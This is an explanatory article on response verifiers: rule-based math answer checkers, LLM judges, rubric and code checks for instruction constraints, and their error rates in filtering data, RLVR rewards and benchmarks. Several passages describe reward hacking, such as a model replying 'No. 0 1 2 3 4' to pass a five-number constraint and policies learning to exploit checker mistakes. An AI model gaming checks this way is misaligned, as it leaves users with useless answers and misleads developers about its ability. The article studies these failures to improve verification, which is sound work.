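# Response verifiers for math answers and instructions: filtering training data, rewarding models and selecting outputs

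## What a response verifier is and what it is used for

A response verifier is a program or model that takes a prompt and a language model's response, then accepts or rejects the response. Some verifiers return a score instead. Developers use verifiers because training or testing a language model produces far more responses than people can read.

If a math question's stored answer is 1/2 and a response ends in "0.5", the response is right, but a checker that compares the two strings character by character will reject it. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) uses this example to introduce its survey of 58 studies of verifier errors. Instructions can also require different kinds of checks. For example, a user might ask for a friendly reply to a customer's complaint in under 100 words. A few lines of code can count the words, but friendliness is harder to check because a person or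 a model has to read the reply and judge it.

The *reference answer* is the stored answer to the math question, and it can be wrong. A *rule-based checker* is a verifier made of fixed code, such as a word count or a comparison of two answers. For math, the code extracts the final answer from the response, rewrites it in a standard form and compares it with the reference answer (Xin, 2026, *Where the Verifier Fails*). Very small differences can change the verdict. Xin tested two configurations of Math-Verify, a widely used checking library, and both rejected the typesetting code for one half when a full stop followed it.

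An *LLM judge* is a language model used as a verifier, either prompted or specially trained for the task. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) uses a typical LLM judge for trivia and medical questions. This small Llama model takes the question, the reference answer and the response's answer as input, and outputs YES or NO. For math, the paper uses Math-Verify, and for programming tasks it runs the generated program against test cases.

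A *hard constraint* is a requirement in an instruction that code can check, such as a length, a format or a keyword. Checking a *soft constraint*, such as style or content, takes some understanding of the text. *VerIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) checks hard constraints with code and soft ones with a language model, then averages the two results, each of which is 0 or 1. A reply that meets the length limit but has the wrong tone would score one half. For longer lists of requirements, developers often write a *rubric*, a set of yes-or-no criteria for one prompt, and have an LLM judge each criterion separately.

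### Three uses of one set of verdicts

Suppose a developer asks a model for the probability that exactly one of two fair coins lands heads. The reference answer is 1/2. The developer samples eight responses, which differ because the model chooses its words partly at random. Three end in "1/2" and two in "0.5". Two end in "1/3", a mistake that comes from treating no heads, one head and two heads as equally likely. One ends in "1/3, not 1/2". A crude checker takes the last number in each response and compares it with the reference answer as a string. It accepts the three responses that end in "1/2" and the one that ends in "not 1/2", and rejects the other four.

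The developer can keep the four accepted responses as training text and leave out the 0.5 responses. Generating several responses and keeping only those that pass is called *rejection sampling*, and supervised fine-tuning usually follows it. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. Supervised fine-tuning takes prompts paired with responses and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the text of those responses more probable. The model learns to imitate whatever the examples contain, so the wrong response in this set counts as much as each of the three right ones.

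Filtering with a verifier can remove more than half of the generated examples. In *Tülu 3*, the report on a family of open models, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) ran more than 66,000 generated examples through code that checks constraints, and about 26,000 passed. Passing such a filter shows only that a particular checker accepted the response. In *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) therefore treat correctness as relative to the verifier, and ask developers who release datasets to report the verifier's version, the filtering rule and the known failures.

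The verdicts can also serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. The model being trained, called the *policy*, produces responses, and the verifier scores them. The training algorithm then makes high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less probable, and the updated model produces new responses. This method is called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, or RLVR. A common algorithm for it, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each response's score with the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

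In the coin example, half the responses are rewarded, so GRPO makes the four accepted responses more likely and the four rejected ones less likely. Rejection therefore makes the two correct 0.5 responses less likely, which it did not do in fine-tuning. The policy is also rewarded for giving a wrong answer and then mentioning another fraction. If the policy produces that pattern often enough, it can learn to do so regularly, which makes the checker's mistake an *exploitable error*.

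Or the developer can leave the model unchanged and use the verifier when a user asks a question. In *best-of-N* selection, the model generates several responses, here eight, and the user sees the one the verifier rates highest. Wrongly rejecting a good response matters little as long as the verifier accepts another good one, because the user sees only one. But a wrongly accepted response can reach the user. If the response is picked at random from the four accepted ones, it is wrong one time in four.

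For math, the crude checker cannot select outputs for a user's new question, because the user does not supply the reference answer it needs. Selection then requires a verifier that works without one. Code that counts words needs no reference answer, so it can filter training data, reward models and select outputs. For example, in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) use short Python functions that check constraints both to reward a policy and to assemble pairs of good and bad responses for a different training method.

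Developers also use these checkers to grade models. Xin points out that the programs that supply rewards in math training also produce accuracy figures on public benchmarks. A fault in one of them can therefore distort both a model's training and its published score.

### Verdicts against the truth

A verifier either accepts or rejects a response, and the response is either good or bad, so there are four possible outcomes. The table shows which outcome each of the eight coin responses falls under. A response counts as good if its final answer equals one half.

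| | Good response | Bad response |
|---|---|---|
| **Verifier accepts** | True positive: 3 | False positive: 1 |
| **Verifier rejects** | False negative: 2 | True negative: 2 |

A *false positive* is a bad response that the verifier accepts, and a *false negative* is a good response that it rejects. Four measures can be calculated from the counts.

| Measure | Definition | Coin example |
|---|---|---|
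| True-positive rate (TPR) | Share of good responses that the verifier accepts | 3 of 5, or 0.60 |
| False-positive rate (FPR) | Share of bad responses that the verifier accepts | 1 of 3, or 0.33 |
| Precision | Share of accepted responses that are good | 3 of 4, or 0.75 |
| Youden index (J) | TPR minus FPR | 0.27 |

Unlike TPR and FPR, precision, the share of accepted responses that are good, depends on the responses as well as on the verifier. If TPR and FPR stay the same, a harder question draws fewer good responses, so a larger share of the accepted ones are bad. Precision is the measure that matters most directly to someone building a training set, because the accepted responses become the training examples.

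J measures how well the verifier separates good responses from bad. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) applies it to RLVR. At J = 1 the verifier is perfect. At J = 0 its verdicts carry no information. For example, a verifier that accepts everything has a TPR of 1 and an FPR of 1, so its J is 0. Below 0 the verifier accepts a larger share of bad responses than of good ones, and training on its verdicts makes the policy worse.

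Real verifiers vary widely on this measure. Gupta and Joshi cite tests on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, in which a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct responses and accepted no incorrect ones, for a J of about 0.90. An LLM judge in the same tests rejected 16.2% of correct responses and accepted 33.6% of incorrect ones, for a J of about 0.50. Checkers that match answers tend to err by rejecting correct responses, and LLM judges tend to err by accepting incorrect ones, though there are exceptions.

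J does not account for the pattern of a verifier's errors, but a verifier that errs at random affects training very differently from one that errs whenever a certain phrase appears. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) found that such patterns can lead to quite different training outcomes, which neither J nor the overall error rate predicts well.

Checks on instructions also produce false negatives and false positives. In *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) give the example of an instruction to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake". A model that puts the sentence in bold has followed the instruction, but a simple text match fails because of the asterisks that mark bold type. To avoid such false negatives, they added a looser check that also tests the response with the asterisks, the first line or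 the last line removed, and accepts it if any version passes. The looser check introduces false positives, because a reply that exceeds its word limit may pass once its first line is removed.

### Wrong verdicts and specification errors

A verifier can be right to pass a response that is still useless. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) gave the model DeepSeek V4 Pro a request and required the response to contain exactly five numbers. The model replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4," and passed. On a scale from 1 to 10, three LLM judges gave the reply an average of 2.00 for how well it answered the request. The model's answer to the same request without the constraint had scored 9.33.

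The counting code there has a *specification error*, which means that it works as written but does not check what the user wanted. Even a mathematical proof does not prevent this kind of error. The tools for Dafny, a programming language, prove that a program meets a written specification. If that specification is weak, the proof is still valid, but *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes the resulting reward as "correct but misaligned".

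A more accurate verifier reduces wrong verdicts but doesn't fix a bad specification. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured these two problems separately in models they trained on medical and science questions, with an LLM judge applying rubrics. To find wrong verdicts, they gave the same responses and rubrics to a panel of three stronger models and looked for criteria that the training judge had credited but the whole panel rejected. To find faults in the rubrics, they had strong judges compare responses from before and after training, with and without seeing the rubric. A better training judge made wrong verdicts much rarer. Even with the better judge, judges who saw the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges who didn't see it preferred the model from before training.

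Whether a verdict is an error can depend on what the developer counts as a good response. For example, a response can reach the correct answer, 1/2, through two mistakes that cancel out. Accepting it is right if the aim is a correct final answer, but Gupta and Joshi count the acceptance as a false positive if the aim is valid reasoning. A wrong reference answer is easier to classify. The verifier may compare the response with the reference correctly, but the verdict is still wrong when measured against the truth, and the data needs correcting.

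### A short history

Newer models have long overtaken the scores of the systems described below. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) released GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school math problems, and trained a verifier to estimate the probability that a solution is correct. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem and labelled each by its final answer alone, so some solutions with flawed reasoning were labelled correct. At test time, the verifier ranked 100 new solutions to each problem and the system returned the top one. This improved results about as much as using a model 30 times larger would have. Results got worse beyond 400 solutions per problem, and the researchers suspected that the wider search found more incorrect solutions that the verifier scored highly.

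Instructions that code can check became a standard test in 2023, when Zhou and colleagues published IFEval, a set of 541 prompts covering 25 types of instruction. GPT-4 followed every instruction in about 77% of the prompts. A year later, in *Tülu 3*, Lambert and colleagues used this kind of check to reward a model during training and named the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Earlier systems had commonly used a reward model, which learns to predict people's preferences. *Tülu 3* replaced it with a verification function that rewarded the policy only for responses that passed. The training set held about 30,000 prompts, half of them math problems and half instructions with constraints. *Tülu 3* acknowledges that others had already trained models this way on math alone.

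The method spread in 2025 with a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes rule-based rewards for correct answers and for the required format, with 16 sampled responses per question. The company avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen policies exploit them in large-scale training. On AIME 2024, a competition for strong high-school students, the accuracy of its first version, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common answer among several responses raised it to 86.7%. For the final model, the company also used rejection sampling to build fine-tuning data. Most open reasoning models now rely on RLVR, according to Gupta and Joshi.

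## Checking a math answer against a reference

DeepSeek's rule-based rewards, like most RLVR on math, depend on whether a response's final answer equals the reference answer. A person can usually tell at a glance, but a program needs several steps and can reject a correct answer at any of them.

### From response to verdict

The program first has to find the final answer in the model's response. Developers usually ask the model to put it inside `\boxed{}`, a command for drawing a box around text in the typesetting language LaTeX, and the code reads the last box. If there is no box, the code can search for a phrase such as "the answer is" or take the last number. Math-Verify, a library from the AI company Hugging Face, tries such patterns in order of priority, according to SourcePulse's *Math-Verify*, a summary of the project. Gupta and Joshi cite evidence that the extraction method alone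 can shift scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, by up to 10 points.

The code then normalises the answer by removing differences that have no mathematical meaning. For example, it might delete spaces and dollar signs and replace `\dfrac`, which prints a larger fraction, with `\frac`. Next, a parser turns the text into a mathematical object, so that `1/2` becomes the number one half instead of three characters. Math-Verify does this with SymPy, a Python library for algebra.

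Verifiers commonly compare the result with the reference answer in three ways. A string test passes if the two normalised texts are identical. A number test computes both values and passes if they are close enough. An algebra test subtracts one expression from the other and passes if the difference simplifies to zero. The algebra test can be slow, so it usually runs last and with a time limit, but some answers need it. For example, (1 − p²)/3 and (−p² + 1)/3 are different strings, and neither has a single numerical value because p is unknown, but their difference simplifies to zero.

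Suppose a question asks for a probability x, and the reference answer is `\frac{1}{2}`, the LaTeX code for one half. Five responses give that answer in different forms. The table shows how a simple checker handles each one. The checker ignores percent signs, runs the three tests in order and stops when a response passes one.

| Final answer | String test | Number test | Algebra test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
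| `\frac{1}{2}` | Same text | Not needed | Not needed | Accepted |
| `1/2` | Different text | 0.5 and 0.5 | Not needed | Accepted |
| `0.5` | Different text | 0.5 and 0.5 | Not needed | Accepted |
| `50%` | Different text | 50 and 0.5 | Difference is 49.5 | Rejected |
| `x = 1/2` | Different text | An equation has no value | Cannot subtract a number from an equation | No verdict |

All five answers are right, but the checker accepts only three. It would accept the other two if it also divided by 100 after a percent sign and kept only the right-hand side of an answer that starts with "x =". But these rules can cause new errors. If another question asks for a percentage and its reference answer is 50, dividing by 100 turns the correct response "50%" into 0.5, and the checker rejects it. Ignoring the percent sign can cause errors too, since the checker in the table would accept "0.5%" as one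 half. And code that discards the left-hand side without checking it would accept "y = 1/2" when the question asked for x.

An answer can have the right value and still be wrong. If a question asks for an expression to be simplified, a model could copy the expression unchanged, and the result would equal the reference answer. *CompassVerifier* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists this among more than 30 recurring causes of mistaken verdicts. A checker given only the two answers cannot catch this error, because the requirement to simplify is in the question.

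The developer must also decide what to do when the parser crashes or runs out of time, as with "x = 1/2" above. The simplest choice is to count this as a rejection, but that penalises correct answers written in unusual forms. The code could instead try another parser, pass the response to an LLM judge or leave it out of the training batch. Xin recommends counting these cases separately when measuring a checker. If crashes count as rejections, a checker that crashes on every input has a false-positive rate of zero, because it never accepts a wrong answer.

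### Rewrites that prove an error

Measuring how often a checker rejects right answers usually requires people or a stronger model to decide which answers are right. Xin avoided this by rewriting reference answers in ways that cannot change their meaning, such as adding a space or replacing `\frac` with `\dfrac`. Because the rewritten answers are known to be right, any rejection is a false negative. Xin also made edits that do change the meaning, such as adding 1 to a number, so any acceptance of those answers is a false positive.

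The audit used 43 kinds of rewrite and 4,990 reference answers, 2,000 of them synthetic, and produced 307,420 verdicts. Xin tested four configurations: Math-Verify with its default setting, which looks for LaTeX; Math-Verify restricted to plain expressions; a string normaliser from the DeepSeek-Math project; and a cascade of the string, number and algebra tests. Some checkers aren't meant to handle every form of answer, so Xin scored each one only on the forms within its stated scope.

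| Configuration | Equivalent rewrites accepted | Same, without synthetic answers | Inputs that got a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math string normaliser | 95.2% | 87.8% | 100% |
| Cascade of three tests | 87.3% | 88.3% | 87.3% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX (default) | 79.9% | 84.1% | 100% |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions | 53.8% | 57.5% | 100% |

Acceptance ranged from 53.8% to 95.2%, but the two figures cover different answers. The string normaliser rejects all sets and all unreduced fractions, such as 12/36 for 1/3, but the scoring leaves these out as out of scope. It also leaves out several LaTeX forms that the plain setting of Math-Verify mostly rejects. Xin's counts imply that the string normaliser accepted about 87% of all 31,266 rewrites and the plain setting about 42%.

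The two Math-Verify settings disagreed on 49.9% of the 31,266 rewrites. Much of the disagreement comes from answers in forms that the plain setting isn't meant to read, but a developer who picks the wrong setting would still run into this problem. Papers rarely state which setting they used, so Xin asks researchers to report the checker's version and extraction settings along with their accuracy figures.

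Whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the default Math-Verify setting's failures within its scope, and 74.1% of the plain setting's. Trimming the answer before parsing it could remove many of these failures. The cascade crashed on 12.7% of the equivalent rewrites but judged all the others correctly.

The cascade also accepts some wrong whole-number answers because its number test allows a relative difference of one part in 10,000. An error of one falls within that tolerance when the reference is 10,000 or more. When Xin changed whole-number answers by one, the cascade accepted every wrong answer at or above this threshold and rejected every one below it. The overall false-positive rate on these answers was 16.0%, so the average doesn't show this pattern. The other three configurations rejected all the wrong answers. Comparing whole numbers exactly would fix the problem.

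A stricter tolerance for all answers would also fix this problem, but it would reject more correct answers. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that asks how long two people will take to do a job together if one can do it alone in 12 days and the other in 14. The reference answer is 6.46 days, and a model answered 84/13, the exact value. The two differ by about 2.4 parts in 10,000, so the cascade's current tolerance already rejects the exact answer.

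### Giving rejected answers a second look

Xin's rewrites show which forms a checker rejects, but models don't use all those forms equally often. Xu and colleagues studied answers that a model had written. They had a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model answer each of more than 250,000 math problems four times, then ran Prime Verifier, a common rule-based checker, on the responses. They kept the 226,000 responses that had a boxed answer but failed the check. Two larger language models then judged these responses, and a response counted as correct only if both models accepted it. The researchers reviewed 200 of these by hand and found one mistake.

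About 87,000 of the responses the checker rejected, or 38.5%, were correct. The paper's abstract makes the percentage sound like a share of all responses. The model wrote about a million responses, so if the checker was right to accept most of the others, it rejected roughly a tenth of all correct responses.

Ordinary language caused the most trouble. One problem asks whether a stopped clock or a slow one shows the correct time more often. The reference answer is a full sentence, and the model's answer is "stopped". Differences in formatting came next, followed by differences in notation, such as a range written as an interval in one answer and an inequality in the other.

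False negatives also waste training prompts. If the checker rejects every response to a prompt, GRPO has no reward differences to learn from. Early in one training run, Prime Verifier found no correct response for 50% of prompts, compared with 35% for the larger models.

Large models are too slow and expensive to check every rejection during training, so Xu and colleagues trained TinyV, a small model with 1.5 billion parameters. They trained it on 159,000 answers, half correct and half incorrect. Some were real rejected answers, and others were variations written by a larger model. TinyV receives the question, the reference answer and the model's final answer, and outputs "True" or "False". It runs only when Prime Verifier has rejected a response, and if it outputs "True", the response gets the reward.

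To test TinyV, the researchers trained two models with GRPO on 5,000 problems, once with Prime Verifier alone and once with TinyV added. They chose problems on which the checker was known to give false negatives. They also built a benchmark, HardVerify-Math, from 250 questions whose answers are hard to check. The table gives accuracy after training.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B, rules only | Qwen2.5-7B, with TinyV | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rules only | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with TinyV |
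|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.6% | 68.7% | 62.7% | 69.1% |
| MATH-500 | 72.4% | 73.4% | 79.8% | 80.8% |
| AMC | 44.6% | 43.4% | 48.2% | 53.0% |
| Olympiad Bench | 31.7% | 32.4% | 38.0% | 37.0% |

Most of the gain is on HardVerify-Math. Averaged over the other three benchmarks, TinyV added 0.2 points for the first model and 1.6 for the second. Prime Verifier also graded those three benchmarks, so any correct answers in forms it rejects would have counted as wrong. The results are good evidence that TinyV helps with answers that rules handle badly, but weak evidence that it improves mathematical ability in general.

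TinyV added about 6% to the training time. A version that wrote out an analysis before its verdict performed about as well, but training took 53.7 hours instead of 18.7. Training only on problems with simple answers would avoid the need for an extra model, but the first model reached only 53.0% on HardVerify-Math when trained this way on 5,000 problems from another dataset.

### Trained answer verifiers and their benchmarks

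TinyV receives only the final answer, which other code extracts from the response. In *xVerify*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained verifiers that read the whole response and find the final answer themselves. They collected responses from 19 language models to questions from 24 datasets. GPT-4o labelled each response twice, and people checked all the test examples and the more difficult training examples. To teach the verifiers that different forms can be equivalent, the researchers rewrote each math answer in three to five other ways. The training set had about 43,000 examples, and the verifiers ranged from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters.

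On the math questions in the xVerify paper's test set, the 7-billion-parameter xVerify model judged 96.4% of responses correctly, compared with 95.8% for GPT-4o and 86.7% for Math-Verify. Even the smallest xVerify model reached 94.6%. On math questions from datasets not used in training, the smallest model's accuracy fell to 91.9%, while the 7-billion-parameter model's fell less, to 94.9%. Running GPT-4o on the whole test set, including the non-math questions, cost $13.09 at 2025 prices. That is about a fifth of a cent per response, but a training run can require hundreds of thousands of verdicts.

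These results depend heavily on which responses are in the test. Liu and colleagues built a harder test, VerifierBench, from more than 1.3 million responses. They discarded the responses on which several language models agreed and had people label many of the rest. On its math questions, the 8-billion-parameter xVerify was right only 64.3% of the time, and GPT-4o 63.9%. The researchers' own verifier, CompassVerifier, reached 79.4% with 7 billion parameters and 84.1% with 32 billion.

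CompassVerifier had an advantage because its training data came from the same collection of responses as the test examples, though the two sets didn't overlap. The training data also included equivalent versions of complicated formulas and examples modelled on known mistakes. Adding both raised the 7-billion-parameter version's accuracy across all subjects from 84.0% to 87.5%. CompassVerifier can also label a response as invalid, for instance if it breaks off or repeats itself endlessly. When Liu and colleagues used it to reward a model in GRPO training, the model did better on competition math than one trained with Math-Verify.

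Two other benchmarks share the name VerifyBench. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) has 1,000 questions, each with one correct and one incorrect response. *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) has 3,989 difficult questions in math, physics, chemistry and biology, each with one long response from the model QwQ-32B. People labelled the responses in both benchmarks. The table compares accuracy on math questions, except for the benchmark by Yan, Jiang and colleagues, where it shows accuracy on numbers and expressions.

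| Test | Math-Verify | GPT-4o | xVerify (7B or 8B) | CompassVerifier (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xVerify test set | 86.7% | 95.8% | 96.4% | – |
| xVerify, new datasets | 87.7% | 94.8% | 94.9% | – |
| VerifierBench | – | 63.9% | 64.3% | 79.4% |
| VerifyBench (Yan and colleagues), numbers | 83.6% | 94.8% | – | – |
| VerifyBench (Yan and colleagues), expressions | 72.0% | 90.2% | – | – |
| VerifyBench (Li and colleagues) | – | – | 81.6% | – |

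Math-Verify did far worse on other types of answer in Yan and colleagues' benchmark, scoring 19.4% on multiple-choice questions and 8.6% on answers in words. Half the responses were wrong, so a checker that rejected everything would have scored 50%. The lower scores suggest that the benchmark counted a missing verdict as an error. LLM judges also relied heavily on the reference answer. Llama 4 Scout, for example, was right 90.0% of the time with it and 74.0% without it.

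Yan and colleagues also made a harder version from 1,000 responses on which five language models had split three to two. The best judge, GPT-4o, scored 72.6%, only slightly above the 70.9% that a checker would have scored by rejecting every response. The wording of the prompt also has a large effect. When Liu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-72B on this version, it scored 78.5% with their prompt and about 63% with the benchmark's own.

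A verifier can also reject many correct responses and still have fairly high accuracy. On the math questions in Li and colleagues' benchmark, the 8-billion-parameter xVerify had an accuracy of 81.6% but accepted only 55.8% of the correct responses. Qwen3-14B, a general model that reasons before giving its verdict, accepted 80.1% of them and had an accuracy of 85.4%. Math was the hardest subject for xVerify, which judged 96% of the chemistry responses correctly.

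### Rules, a model or both

A developer can use rules alone, a model alone, or rules followed by a model, as TinyV does.

| Arrangement | Typical errors | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | Rejects right answers in unfamiliar forms | Very low |
| Model only | Often accepts wrong answers, though some trained verifiers reject too much | One model call per response |
| Rules, then model | Rejects fewer right answers but accepts more wrong ones | One model call per rejected response |

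The effect of adding a model is easy to calculate. Say the rules accept a share t of good responses and a share f of bad ones. Of the responses they reject, the model accepts a share t′ of the good ones and f′ of the bad ones. Together they have:

- TPR = t + (1 − t)t′
- FPR = f + (1 − f)f′

Neither the TPR nor the FPR can go down, because the model can accept a response that the rules reject but can't reject one that they accept. Whether this is an improvement depends mostly on f′. In the MATH-500 tests that Gupta and Joshi cite, the rule-based checker had t = 0.896 and f = 0, and the LLM judge had t′ = 0.838 and f′ = 0.336. If the judge had the same rates on the responses that the rules reject, the combined TPR would be 98.3% and the FPR 33.6%. The Youden index would fall from about 0.90 for the rules alone to 0.65. To raise it, the judge would have to accept fewer than about 9% of the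 incorrect responses.

A better judge can make the combination worthwhile. In *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used it to raise TPR by about 3 points while keeping precision above 98%. The combination also takes less computation than a model alone, especially once the policy gets most answers right and the rules accept most of them. Yan and colleagues note that an LLM judge that writes out its reasoning can take about as much computation as generating the responses.

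If false positives are the bigger concern, the second verifier can check the responses that the first one accepts. Li and colleagues recommend starting with a general model that accepts most good responses and then running a specialised verifier on those it accepts. A response then has to pass both, which reduces false positives but adds false negatives.

### Right answers from faulty reasoning

All of these verifiers judge the final answer. Chen and colleagues describe the task as E(q, r, a) = ψ(ε(q, r), a), where ε extracts the final answer from the response r to the question q, and ψ compares it with the reference answer a. xVerify reads the whole response, but the reasoning matters only for finding the final answer.

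A verifier that checks only the final answer can accept a response that used a bad method. For example, a model might simplify 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes. This gives 1/4, which is correct, so the verifier accepts the response and adds the bad method to the training data or rewards it. The verifier would catch the same mistake on 12/24, where crossing out the twos gives 1/4 instead of 1/2. A model that picks at random among four options will be right a quarter of the time, and the verifier accepts those guesses too.

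A model can also work out the right result but then state a different final answer. Li and colleagues told their annotators to mark such responses as wrong. A verifier could check each step of the reasoning instead of only the answer, but Liu and colleagues note that step-by-step verifiers are unstable and expensive, and haven't been clearly better than final-answer checks in reinforcement learning.

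## Checking whether a response follows its instructions

An instruction usually contains several requirements, and many different replies could satisfy it, so there is no reference answer to compare with the response, as there is for a math problem. Developers therefore split the instruction into separate constraints, check each one and combine the verdicts.

### Splitting an instruction into constraints

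Suppose a company gives a model this instruction: "Write a friendly reply to this complaint in under 100 words. Include the order number, apologise exactly once and don't promise a refund." The table lists the five constraints in this instruction and shows whether code or an LLM judge checks each one.

| Constraint | Check | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Under 100 words | Code | Counting takes no understanding of the text |
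| Includes the order number | Code | The exact string is known |
| Friendly tone | Judge | No list of words defines friendliness |
| Apologises exactly once | Judge | "We regret the delay" is an apology without the word "sorry" |
| Doesn't promise a refund | Judge | "We can't offer a refund" contains the word but promises nothing |

Code that checked the last two constraints by searching for "sorry" or "refund" would run without crashing, but it would have a specification error. The task itself also needs a criterion, since a reply can meet all five constraints without dealing with the complaint.

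Some constraints are too vague for either kind of check. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 21 constraints for business writing such as marketing emails and internal memos. One is to keep paragraphs short, "ideally 2-4 sentences". Code can count the sentences, but it is unclear from the wording whether five would be a violation. Another is to use positive language, with "problem" and "risk" given as examples of words to avoid. The researchers scored this constraint with code, although a plain word search would penalise a reassuring phrase like "no risk".

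A developer who adds constraints to a prompt already knows what they are, but a model usually has to find the constraints in prompts written by users. For *SEQUOR* (2026), a benchmark of long conversations, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues had a language model extract constraints from real chats. To filter out subjective constraints, such as "Write a creative response", they paired each constraint with 100 tasks and asked three judges whether the responses followed it. They kept the constraint only if all three judges agreed on at least 70% of the tasks. This and several other filters left 1,446 constraints.

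### A word limit in code

The check for the word limit can be very short:

```python
def under_100_words(response):
    return len(response.split()) < 100
```

Python's `split` cuts the text at spaces and line breaks, and `len` counts the pieces. The pieces don't always match what a person would call words.

| Text | Pieces counted | Words a person would count |
|---|---|---|
| `state-of-the-art design` | 2 | 2 or 5 |
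| `Sorry - we were late` | 5 | 4 |
| `Sorry/we were late` | 3 | 4 |
| `- Full details below` (a list item) | 4 | 3 |
| An empty reply | 0 | 0 |

These differences only matter near the limit, but models often write close to it. One remedy is to define a word in the prompt. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tells the models that a word is anything between two spaces or line breaks, so "state-of-the-art" counts as one. The code then counts words as the instruction defines them, even where the definition is unusual.

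An empty reply passes a check for a maximum word count, so the developer also needs a minimum length or a separate check that the reply does the task. The limit is also easy to get wrong, because "under 100 words" excludes a reply of exactly 100 words, while "at most 100 words" includes it. Test replies of 99, 100 and 101 words would expose a mistake.

Keyword counts have edge cases. If the instruction is to use the word "fee" twice, `response.count("fee")` also finds it inside "coffee", "feel" and "feedback". Searching for the whole word fixes this but misses "fees" and, unless the code ignores capitals, "Fee". Whether those should count depends on the instruction, so the developer has to decide before writing the code.

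### IFEval and IFBench

IFEval, the 2023 benchmark by Zhou and colleagues, is a set of such checks. Each of its 25 constraint types is a template with gaps for details such as a word count or a keyword, and a short Python function checks whether the response meets the constraint. A prompt contains up to three constraints. The benchmark uses a strict check of the response as written and a loose check that ignores bold markers and extra first or last lines. For each, it reports the share of prompts in which the model met every constraint and the share of individual constraints it met. These four scores can differ considerably, as in Peng and colleagues' results for GPT-4o.

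| GPT-4o on IFEval | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts with every constraint met | 79.9% | 84.8% |
| Individual constraints met | 85.6% | 89.6% |

The same responses therefore score from 80% to 90%. The looser check removes some false negatives but adds some false positives, and how much each contributes to the gap between strict and loose scores can't be determined from the scores alone.

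By 2025, models with as few as 2 billion parameters scored above 80% on IFEval. Pyatkin and colleagues suspected that models had learned its 25 templates rather than how to follow instructions in general, since developers were generating training data from them. They wrote 58 new constraints, each checked by its own Python function, and released them as IFBench. The constraints cover counting, ratios, words, sentences, formatting, copying from the prompt and a few custom tasks. One requires two statements for every question in the response, and another requires every standard punctuation mark, including the interrobang (?!).

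IFBench has 300 prompts, with one or two constraints each. The underlying requests come from previously unreleased chats with real users, and people checked that each constraint made sense for its request. *Tülu 3*'s 8-billion-parameter model scored 82.4% on IFEval but 28.9% on IFBench, where leading models of the time, such as GPT-4.1, also scored below 50%. These results are good evidence that IFEval scores overstated models' general skill at following instructions, but they don't show by how much, because the researchers also chose the new constraints to be difficult.

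Both benchmarks contain only constraints that code can check, and Pyatkin and colleagues acknowledge that some seem contrived as a result. Purpura and colleagues make the same complaint about IFEval, citing its limit on the number of words in capital letters. Their own constraints are closer to what a business might ask for, but many need a judge.

### Checkers written by a model

Writing functions by hand works for 25 or 58 templates, but not for thousands of different constraints. A language model can write the functions instead. Peng and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B write Python checks for length, format and keyword constraints, then read the code and found almost no errors. These checks are simple, so the result may not hold for harder ones.

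Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following*, automatically test the code that checks responses. A model writes a separate function to check each constraint, and a model also writes six test cases for each function. The function must run without crashing and get more than 80% of the cases right (at least five of the six). If it fails, the model writes a new one. The researchers keep the functions separate because a single function for a whole instruction often fails to check every constraint.

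Six cases that include both good and bad responses are enough to catch code that crashes or always gives the same verdict, but they catch less serious faults much less reliably. A function that is right on 70% of such cases would still pass the test 42% of the time if its errors on the six cases are independent, and each rewrite gives a faulty function another chance to pass. The model that writes the test cases may also misread the constraint in the same way as the model that writes the function. If both take "under 100 words" to include 100, a function with this mistake will pass. Cases written by a person, especially ones close to the limit, would help with both problems.

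### Bugs that audits found

Even checkers written for a benchmark can contain serious bugs. Vasileva's benchmark gives models up to 12 constraints at once and checks them all with code. Vasileva audited all 55,962 failures reported by an early set of 30 checkers and found problems with 5,733 of those failures, about 10%.

Most of these came from notes that models added to their answers. A model asked to avoid the letter "j" would write an essay without it, then add a note saying it had avoided the letter "j". The checker treated the note as part of the essay and rejected the response, which is a false negative only if the note doesn't count as part of the response. These notes affected some models far more than others, and caused 78% of GPT-5.4 Pro's failures on this constraint. Formatting was the next largest cause. For example, when a response began with the heading "# History", the checker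 treated "#" as its first letter.

To fix this, Vasileva asked models to put the final answer between two tags and scored only the text between them. But some models quoted the instruction about the tags before answering, and the code read the first pair of tags instead of the last. This bug affected at least 7,581 scored results, across all kinds of constraint.

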